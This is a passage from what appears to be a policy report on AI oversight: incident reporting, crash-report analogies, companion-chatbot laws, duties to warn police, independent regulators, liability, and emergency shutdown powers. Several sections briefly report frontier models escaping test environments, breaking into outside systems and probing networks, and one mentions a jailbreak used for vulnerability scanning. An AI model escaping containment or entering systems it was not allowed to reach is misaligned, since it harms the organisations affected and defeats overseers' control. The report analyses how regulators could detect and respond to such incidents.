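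Neither measure expressly requires developers to search for incidents, but both require a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies them. The Under Secretary could require regular searches by using the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those searches would need records, and neither measure requires developers to log what their models do. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum would have been slightly too short for the January break-in.

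Neither measure entitles organizations to a warning when a model has entered their systems. They arguably need one more urgently than the government does, because they have to find out what the model saw or changed. A duty to tell them within the same 72 hours would be easy to add. Neither text requires developers to contain a model during tests either. The containment language that Kelley reported is presumably meant to fill that gap.

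### Crash reports for driverless cars

US road safety regulators chose a much simpler trigger. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, whoever was at fault. Under the order as amended in 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, injures a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. It reports less serious crashes of fully automated cars in monthly batches.

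This kind of crash reporting has two advantages over the frontier laws. A crash is easy to recognize, so the company doesn't have to form a theory about its cause before reporting it. Having two deadlines also lets the regulator collect minor cases without dealing with each one immediately. An AI agency could copy both features, asking for reports of break-ins within 72 hours and of lesser misbehavior once a month.

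The reports have limits as evidence. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can withhold their descriptions of a crash as confidential business information, and some have done so routinely. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with 10 if the first company's cars drove 20 times as far.

Companies can also report a crash but omit its most serious details. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

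Video from the car made the omission fairly easy to prove. The equivalent for an AI model is the transcript of what it did, which stays on the company's computers. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements doesn't cover incident reports, so the government would have to prosecute a false report under general federal law.

### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. Pickwell, the invented vendor of a tool for ranking job applicants, will need a written plan for collecting data on how the tool performs for its customers. It will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. These duties should start to matter in practice for tools like Pickwell's in December 2027, along with the other high-risk requirements.

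| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU duty is much broader than the American ones because it covers breaches of fundamental rights. If Pickwell's tool unlawfully rejects women, that can be a serious incident even though nobody has died and no model has escaped. After reporting it, Pickwell must investigate and correct the problem, and must tell the authorities before changing the tool in any way that would interfere with a later inquiry.

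Discrimination rarely looks like an incident, though. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, and an employer with 40 applicants has too few to tell bias in the tool from chance. Only Pickwell could pool the results from all its customers and notice a pattern, and it would then have to file a report that could drive those customers away. The monitoring plan therefore matters more than the deadline. If regulators accept a plan that never compares men with women, they will get few reports of discrimination.

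Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for those models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. These rules appear to cover the 2026 break-ins, but a developer could argue that they don't apply to an unreleased research model because it isn't on the EU market.

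### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for companion chatbots after the parents of several teenagers who had died by suicide sued AI companies. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

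California adds rules for users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them or encouraging sexual conduct. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for 40 minutes every night will never see the reminder, though that habit may be more worrying than one long session.

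The word "knows" also leaves a gap, because an operator that never asks about age knows of fewer minors and therefore has fewer duties. Requiring every user to prove their age would close the gap, but adults would then have to hand over identity documents before discussing private matters with a chatbot. Software that estimates age from a user's conversations avoids the documents, but it makes some mistakes and requires more analysis of what people write.

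From July 2027, chatbot operators in California must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a high count could reflect many troubled users, good detection, or software that wrongly flags harmless messages, such as a question about why batteries die. Outside testers could help by running scripted conversations with each chatbot and publishing the share in which it responded properly.

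SB 243 lets injured users sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, while the Illinois frontier act gives individuals no right to sue. The difference is partly practical, because a parent can save a conversation and bring it to court, but nobody outside a frontier developer has the records needed to show that the developer broke its framework.

### Whether a company must warn the police

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that it should have warned the police.

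None of the duties on frontier developers would have helped. The attack would not count as a critical safety incident under the Illinois act or the FRONTIER Act, because it involved fewer than 50 victims and no loss of control of a model.

US and Canadian courts generally don't hold people responsible for failing to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the victim. California has since limited this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

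The families can argue that OpenAI was in a similar position because it knew something alarming that nobody else knew, and could have acted with almost no effort. OpenAI can reply that a therapist has a professional relationship with one patient and training in judging danger, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The families would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The police had visited the shooter's home before, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. In *Tarasoff*, too, the psychologist had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go.

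The privacy objection concerns users who never attempt an attack. Suppose Aldous, the invented chatbot company, has 200 million users, of whom 20 a year discuss an attack that they later attempt. Its software flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, which is 20,000 people. Human reviewers then clear 95% of those 20,000, but they also mistakenly clear three of the 18 attackers.

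| Stage | Real attackers | Other people | Share who are real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 18 | 20,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred to the police after human review | 15 | 1,000 | About 1 in 70 |

Fifteen warnings could save many lives. But 1,000 people would be visited by police because of a novel they were writing, a bad joke or a confession of anger they would never have acted on. Some would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous. If people came to expect this, those with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have urged them to get help. A company that feared lawsuits would report many more people, since it could be sued over every attacker it missed but over few of the people it wrongly reported.

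These numbers are a strong argument against a duty to scan every conversation, but a much weaker one against a duty to act on what staff have already read. OpenAI was already scanning, and had found the account serious enough to ban. US law lets a company give the police a user's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so privacy law is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this narrower kind. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life must promptly tell the authorities, but it has no general duty to monitor its users. It isn't clear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

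A sensible American or Canadian rule would apply when an employee has reviewed a conversation and found a credible threat of serious violence against other people. It would not require the threat to be imminent, because in the Tumbler Ridge case eight months passed between OpenAI's ban of the attacker's account and the attack. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under its revised policy. The rule should also protect a company that made a reasonable decision and recorded its reasons. Otherwise, fear of liability would push companies to report too many people.

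The main weakness of such a rule is that a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring large chatbot companies to publish how many accounts they ban for violence, how many of those accounts a person reviewed, and how many they referred to the police.

### Who reads the reports, and who learns from them

In Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. They must review every report from a developer, and may review reports from members of the public. They can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The public can't obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request. The agency's yearly report to the governor and the legislature must include anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

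The federal bill is similar, with yearly reports to Congress and the President from January 2028. It lets developers report incidents in confidence, but its section on incidents, unlike the one on IVO assessments, contains no exemption from freedom-of-information requests. To withhold a report, the government would have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar material, so a developer couldn't be sure that a frank report would stay private.

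Anonymity is difficult when only a few companies are large enough to matter. If the agency wrote that a model had escaped a test and entered a platform for sharing AI models, everyone in the industry would know which company it meant. To hide the company's identity, the agency might have to write only that "one loss-of-control incident occurred," which would teach other developers nothing. Neither measure lets the agency send useful details directly to other developers.

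People can die when a warning about a near miss stays within one company. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting program for near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection doesn't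 cover accidents or crimes. The program has collected more than two million reports.

The AI laws, by contrast, set fines for failing to report but offer developers no benefit for being frank. The report also goes to an office that can use it as evidence that the developer broke its own framework. The developer's lawyers will presumably write the shortest statement the law allows, and Illinois requires only a "short and plain" one.

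NASA's program wouldn't transfer directly to AI. It protects individual pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands and have little to gain from a near miss, whereas an AI company may have profited from the haste that caused one. If the company received immunity for every incident it reported, it could avoid penalties just by filing reports. Protecting the individual engineer makes more sense. An engineer could report a near miss to a body with no power to fine anyone, which would remove the company's name and send the technical lesson to every frontier developer within days. Rivals might guess whose model it was, but they would also know what to check in their own tests. The protection wouldn't cover incidents in which a model entered someone else's system, just as aviation's doesn't cover accidents, and the government would publish its findings about those incidents with the company's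 name.

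## The case for an independent oversight body, and its possible forms

Near-miss reports are useful only if someone outside the companies collects and compares them, and audits have little value unless someone checks the auditors. Existing government departments could share this work, or an oversight body could do it. Such a body is a public or publicly backed institution, independent of the companies, that sets rules, supervises auditors or enforces duties. The idea has new supporters in Congress. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, notes that Abdul El Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models.

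### Why companies and auditors may need a supervisor

The argument for oversight starts with the harm AI could do to people who aren't customers. If Aldous, the invented chatbot company, releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used the chatbot or had any say in how Aldous tested it. Customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving, but these victims can't. Governments usually act for outsiders in this position, such as people who live downwind of a factory.

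Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that spends two more months on safety tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others. According to a September 2026 New York Times report summarized by Lau and colleagues, OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, and executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Four subscribers to AI services then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whatever the merits of that suit, companies take much less legal risk by obeying a public rule that applies to all of them than by agreeing among themselves to be careful.

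Private auditors can't fill this gap alone, because they also compete for customers, and a customer has little reason to look for flaws in a favourable audit.

Someone also has to compare incidents across companies. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems. An engineer at one company can study only that company's logs. Suppose five developers each see their models escape a test environment twice a year. Each developer might reasonably blame a fault in its own test setup, but someone who saw all ten cases might notice that eight began with the same mistake, such as a simulated network with a live internet connection.

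These reasons justify different powers. A body that compares incidents needs access to reports but no power to punish anyone, while one that supervises auditors needs authority over them. Only the harm to outsiders and the pressure to hurry justify binding rules on developers. A legislature could therefore accept all of these reasons and still divide the work among several bodies.

### What could go wrong with a public body

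A president who controlled an AI regulator would gain influence over some of the most valuable companies in the world. The regulator could approve a friendly company's model quickly and delay a critic's, and outsiders would struggle to tell a political delay from a technical one. A president could also discourage the regulator from acting at all. In September, President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth, and an agency whose head he could fire would probably have held back from regulating.

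Capture by industry is a less visible danger. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews line by line a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually the developer. Under OpenAI's framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would develop important methods with the companies it measures.

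Financial auditing provides a crude example of capture. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an employee of the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms. The employee brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Later leaks came from inside the board, including one from an employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. Partners used the lists to revise their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over this and over cheating in staff exams.

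Rules can also arrive too late. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its main regulations, which seems optimistic. Part of the delay is deliberate, because US agencies must normally publish binding rules in draft, take comments and give reasons. Khan defends that process as a protection against capture, so a legislature that wants a faster body may have to accept one that is easier to influence.

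The strength of the objection that an oversight body would duplicate existing regulators' work depends on what the body would regulate. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews AI in medical devices, bank supervisors examine credit models, and road safety regulators collect reports on driverless cars. An agency for all AI would know less about medicine than the FDA does and would make device makers file a second set of paperwork. The objection is therefore strong against such an agency but weak against a body for frontier models, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector.

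Existing agencies can still investigate frontier developers. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. But the FTC was investigating after the incidents, for possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it has no general power to require a safety test before a release. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the President's AI task force, so the political problem applies to the FTC too.

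### Liability and insurance as an alternative

The main alternative to a regulator is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. A court doesn't have to predict which models are dangerous. A developer that expects to pay will look for the cheapest effective precautions itself, and an insurer will charge careless developers more.

This works fairly well for frequent, moderate harms. If a hiring tool from Pickwell, the invented twelve-person vendor, unlawfully rejects women, a court can estimate the lost wages, and Pickwell's insurer or its customers can probably pay them. An insurer that covers 500 such vendors will also learn from the claims which tests predict harm. The main difficulty is that a rejected applicant must find out what happened before she can sue.

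Very large harms are different, because a company can't lose more than it has. Take the estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance that Aldous's model leads to a pandemic costing $5 trillion, and suppose Aldous and its insurer could pay at most $100 billion.

| | For the public | For Aldous and its insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the pandemic happens | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss in a year | $15 billion | $300 million |
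| Saving from a precaution that halves the risk | $7.5 billion | $150 million |

If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is well worth the money for the public but not for Aldous, because liability gives Aldous only 2% of the incentive it should have. A court would also have to establish that the harm would not have happened without the model, and it could not compensate the dead.

The same problem occurred in Japan's nuclear industry, where unlimited liability did not make the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) careful enough. Japanese law made nuclear plant operators liable without limit and required ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security for each site. In 2008 TEPCO engineers calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima plant could exceed 15 metres, but the company did not build defences against one that high. The official estimate of the cost of the 2011 disaster later passed ¥20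 trillion, more than 160 times the required insurance, and the state had to take control of TEPCO to keep it solvent.

The Fukushima accident also shows that regulators can fail. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude these risks. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier companies to carry explicit cover. Insurers might then send inspectors into the companies, which would be useful. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $5 trillion pandemic, so it has no financial reason to concentrate on preventing the pandemic.

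The law professor Gabriel Weil, one of Brundage's co-authors, has proposed a way to extend liability. If a developer's carelessness causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. This might help in cases like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The proposal would deter much less if the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, and juries would have to put a dollar figure on a disaster that never happened.

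OpenAI's own framework keeps developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard. Courts also sometimes act before harm occurs. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeded, someone would still have to decide what counted as a guardrail and check that it worked, which is much of what an oversight body would do.

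### What makes a body independent

An oversight body's independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, who sets its budget, where its staff can work after they leave, and whether it can publish findings that embarrass the government or a company. Calling the body independent in its founding law does little by itself.

The FRONTIER Act does badly on the first of these. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the IVOs. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets no fixed term, qualifications or limits on dismissal for the post. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it votes on the department's existing under secretaries. If the Under Secretary revoked the licence of Aldous's favourite IVO, Aldous could complain to the Secretary, who could replace the Under Secretary with someone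 more accommodating.

The June draft of the bill was no better. It gave the licensing power to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary of Commerce would also have appointed (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department's job of promoting American business adds to the difficulty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double task until Congress dropped its duty to promote aviation in 1996.

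American law has traditionally protected independent regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect, but this protection has become much weaker. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the President dismiss members of several boards protected by such laws while they challenged their removal in court. Fixed terms, Senate confirmation and seats for both parties still make interference slower and more visible, but a president determined to replace an AI regulator could probably do it.

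Funding is a subtler way to control an oversight body. The FRONTIER Act authorises no funds for the Under Secretary's work, and its only fee covers the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to fund the rest every year, so a company that failed to defeat the law could lobby to cut the office's budget instead. The PCAOB is less exposed to that pressure because it is funded by a compulsory levy, though the SEC must still approve its budget.

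KPMG's leaks show the danger of letting inspectors move freely to the companies they inspect. Banning such moves for several years would reduce that danger, but it would also deter many AI researchers from joining the oversight body, because they can earn far more in industry and want to be able to return. A ban of about a year, combined with a rule that nobody inspects a former employer, seems a reasonable compromise.

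The power to publish costs little money and is hard to take back once used. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President anonymised reports on incidents, but would have no express duty to publish an assessment of how well the IVOs or the rules were working. The Government Accountability Office would provide part of that assessment in its yearly report on the market for IVOs.

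An oversight body shouldn't be completely independent, because voters should be able to replace the people who decide how much risk to accept. Protection from politicians matters most for findings of fact, such as whether a model can help make a pathogen or whether an auditor really ran its tests.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers carry out parts of safety certification on its behalf. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the agency lacks the engineers to check everything. American airlines became much safer during the decades it did this, so delegation isn't always reckless.

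The 737 MAX shows how oversight can fail when a regulator delegates its work to employees of the company it regulates. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

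The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful but still let it act on a single sensor's reading. Many of the FAA's certification engineers did not know how much more powerful it had become. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training airlines would need. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

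It would have helped if the FAA had done the work itself, but that might not have been enough. Between the crashes, the agency had good information from its own staff and still made a terrible decision. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other countries had already done so.

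Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and to review the most important safety assumptions behind a new design before delegating the work. An AI law could follow the same principle by having the government assess new and poorly understood dangers itself and delegate familiar checks. Aldous's IVO would be more independent than a Boeing employee, since it would need a federal licence and have other clients. But Aldous would still choose and pay it to make judgements at least as novel as the one about the nose-down software.

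### Separating investigators from the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, is a more encouraging precedent from aviation. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully separate in the 1970s because an investigator may have to criticise the department's own agencies.

In 1988, after a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, the NTSB recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression for holds of that type. The FAA decided the cost was too high. In May 1996, a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to require the equipment among the causes, and the FAA ordered it in 1998. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it much harder to write a report that faulted the agency.

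The same case shows the limit of the design, because the NTSB was right in 1988 but could not make anyone act. It can only recommend and publish, though the FAA must reply to its recommendations. In return it gets cooperation, because it doesn't fine anyone and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

The FRONTIER Act would combine the roles that Congress separated in aviation. The Under Secretary would set the minimum rules, license the IVO that passed a model, and review the incident report if that model escaped. That official would have a reason to blame the developer and overlook a bad rule or a careless licensing decision. A small AI investigation board could examine the developer, the rule and the licensing decision, and could also run the confidential reporting system for near misses. It would have few cases, so it might borrow specialists instead of employing them all.

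An independent oversight body would need some legal protection, though even that has limits. NTSB members have five-year terms, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party, but President Trump dismissed a member in 2025 before that member's term had ended.

### What the proposed and existing bodies can do

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the best-known American proposal for a new agency in September 2023. Their one-page framework called for an independent body to license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and to audit applicants, with strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. It didn't specify who would appoint the body's leaders. Their narrower 2025 bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, and bar developers from releasing an advanced model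 unless they took part. Neither proposal has become law.

The table compares these proposals with the others and with bodies that already exist.

| Body | Powers over developers | Tests models itself | Supervises auditors | Who controls its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency (2023 framework) | Licenses and audits them | Probably, as part of its audits | Not mentioned | Not specified |
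| Energy Department program (2025 bill) | No release without taking part in tests | Yes | No | Secretary of Energy |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act, a bill) | Sets minimum rules; orders extra assessments of the largest | No such duty | IVOs only | Secretary of Commerce |
| Board for AI auditors (proposal) | None | No | Yes | Government approves its standards |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No | European Commission |
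| EU national authorities | Investigate high-risk systems and order corrections | They can | Notified bodies | National governments, though the AI Act requires independence |
| UK and US testing institutes | None without the company's consent | Yes | No | Government departments |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Registers them and reviews incident reports | No | No | Governor |

Brundage and colleagues proposed the board for AI auditors, a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. They want it to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation and act as quickly as the private sector, with the government giving final approval to its standards. The board would do a good deal about careless auditors but nothing about vague frameworks like Aldous's. The PCAOB model would also leave auditing exposed to politics, because the SEC can dismiss the PCAOB's members at will, and each administration since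 2017 has replaced its chair.

The voluntary accord of September 2026 between the leading companies and the White House includes a weaker version of the same idea, with external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. Unlike a PCAOB-style body, the committee has no statutory authority, and a company that disliked its conclusions could leave the accord.

The EU's arrangement addresses the concern about duplication better than the American proposals do. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles general-purpose models, while national authorities handle high-risk systems. For a bank's credit scorer, the authority is normally the bank's existing financial supervisor. The drawback is uneven enforcement, because each of the 27 countries has to find people who understand the technology. The AI Office also answers to a Commission that wants to promote European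 AI, so its position is in some ways like the Under Secretary's.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI do real technical work but have no authority. Companies give them early access partly because they are not regulators. This arrangement has been productive, but it depends on the goodwill of both companies and governments. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. CAISI has no law protecting it, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

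Companies disagree about whether a testing body should be able to block a release. OpenAI's framework would require an evaluation by CAISI before each release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up. Anthropic has proposed a regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing.

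Illinois gave AI oversight to an agency that mostly deals with floods and tornadoes. The choice makes some sense because the agency also oversees nuclear safety in a state with many reactors. But the agency can't inspect developers or discipline auditors, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

For frontier models, the most convincing arrangement is a regulator that can write rules and discipline auditors, together with a separate investigator that can't punish anyone. The FRONTIER Act already contains most of the provisions for such a regulator. When its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress, they could add Senate confirmation, a fixed term, a levy that funds the whole office and a duty to publish. The incoming majority may be receptive, since Lau and colleagues report that its committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and of the industry's ties to the White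 House.

### Which tests a government should run itself

An oversight body doesn't have to run every test itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to see where governments do the work and where they leave it to private firms. It divides an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

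Governments tended to be more involved in oversight when the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risk was uncertain, the company's claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Where these factors were weak, efficiency mattered more, and private firms often already had the staff and skills. The US government helps collect and judge the evidence that civil aircraft are airworthy, and it also judges the private bodies that share this work. For the security of radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only those bodies.

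This evidence describes what governments do but can't show that they are right to do it. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits worked. They assumed that a regime works well when the auditor suits the risk. The 737 MAX case is a reason for caution about that method, because a regime can look thoroughly public in outline while the manufacturer's employees do much of the oversight work.

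Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, adapt the approach to choosing who develops AI tests. They ask who can develop a test, given the skills, cost, security clearances and model access involved. Among those who can, they ask who would be quickest, who is independent enough, and whether a government could tell if a less independent developer had produced a bad test.

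In one test, experts with access to the internals of Aldous's model try to get detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon out of it while its filters are off. In another, an auditor calculates whether Pickwell's tool shortlists women less often than men.

| Question | Biological weapon test | Hiring tool test |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could the harm to outsiders be? | Mass death | Many unfair rejections |
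| How uncertain is the risk? | Very | Not very; the impact ratio is a familiar measure |
| How hard is it to check the company's claims? | Hard; it takes specialist biologists and access to the model's internals | Fairly easy, if employers hand over complete records |
| How sensitive is the information? | Extremely, and some may be classified | It includes personal data |
| How many companies need the test? | A handful | Potentially thousands |
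| Who should run it? | Government, with outside experts | Private auditors, under public inspection |

Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same answer for developing a test like the biological one, but not for a milder version that studies whether a chatbot helps novices use unclassified information. Because such a study needs no secrets and little special access, they suggest that governments pay several outside groups to develop studies of this kind, and perhaps also require companies to produce tests that others can verify.

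The FRONTIER Act would leave even the most sensitive biological test to a private IVO, except when the government was considering an emergency order. It would be better for government scientists to run the classified part of the test and give the IVO the result. Khan goes further and suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be quicker and more independent than those from a new private industry. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute can lose its funding and become a single point of failure, which is the best argument against relying on government alone. Paying two or three outside groups to maintain their own tests would be a sensible precaution.

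Pickwell's hiring tool needs oversight closer to the system for radio devices. The government can't test every hiring tool, but New York City showed the danger of also failing to supervise the testers. A public body could set the formula, require data from real applicants and repeat a random sample of the audits. This would take a modest number of statisticians, who wouldn't need security clearances.

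## Powers to restrict or stop an AI system

When a test or an audit finds a serious danger in an AI system, someone needs the legal power to take the system out of use. Legislators can require permission before release, let an agency suspend it afterwards, or make the government ask a court for an injunction. The choice matters most while the evidence is still in dispute.

| Arrangement | Who must prove what | During the argument |
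|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | The company must show that the product is safe enough | The product stays off the market |
| Suspension by an agency | The agency needs grounds to act, but can defend them afterwards | The product is out of use once the agency acts |
| Court injunction | The government must persuade a judge | The product stays in use |

When the evidence about a new model from Aldous, the invented chatbot company, is evenly balanced, the outcome depends on which power the government has. Aldous cannot release the model if it needs permission first, but it can keep selling the model if the government needs an injunction to stop it. Under a suspension power, the result depends on how cautious the official in charge is. Most countries require permission before a medicine is sold, but neither the United States nor the EU requires it for general-purpose AI models.

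### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to stop a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, that let people use the models to scan software for weaknesses. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that competing models had it too. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began to return on 1 July.

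The order relied on export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use unprecedented and legally doubtful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had given no public explanation. Outsiders had no stated standard by which to judge the decision, whether or not the danger was real.

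### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer regardless of revenue, including Lowmoor, the invented research lab. Castell would not be covered because its model used too little computing to count as a frontier model.

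The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, a risk could count as imminent because it exists today, even if no disaster is close. On that reading, a model with a 0.3% yearly chance of causing a pandemic might pose an imminent catastrophic risk even if an IVO had found its safeguards acceptable. A court would probably expect more urgency in a section about emergencies, but the sponsors should clarify the definition.

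An IVO would have to refer a very large developer's model to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that it poses such a risk. A hesitant IVO could therefore go on testing for weeks before reaching a conclusion. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral or even answer it. Compliance auditors would have no duty to refer anything. Lowmoor is too small to need an IVO and has no other kind of auditor.

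The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. In the table, days run from when Aldous receives a provisional order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to four congressional committees |
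| 10 | Last day for Aldous to ask for a hearing |
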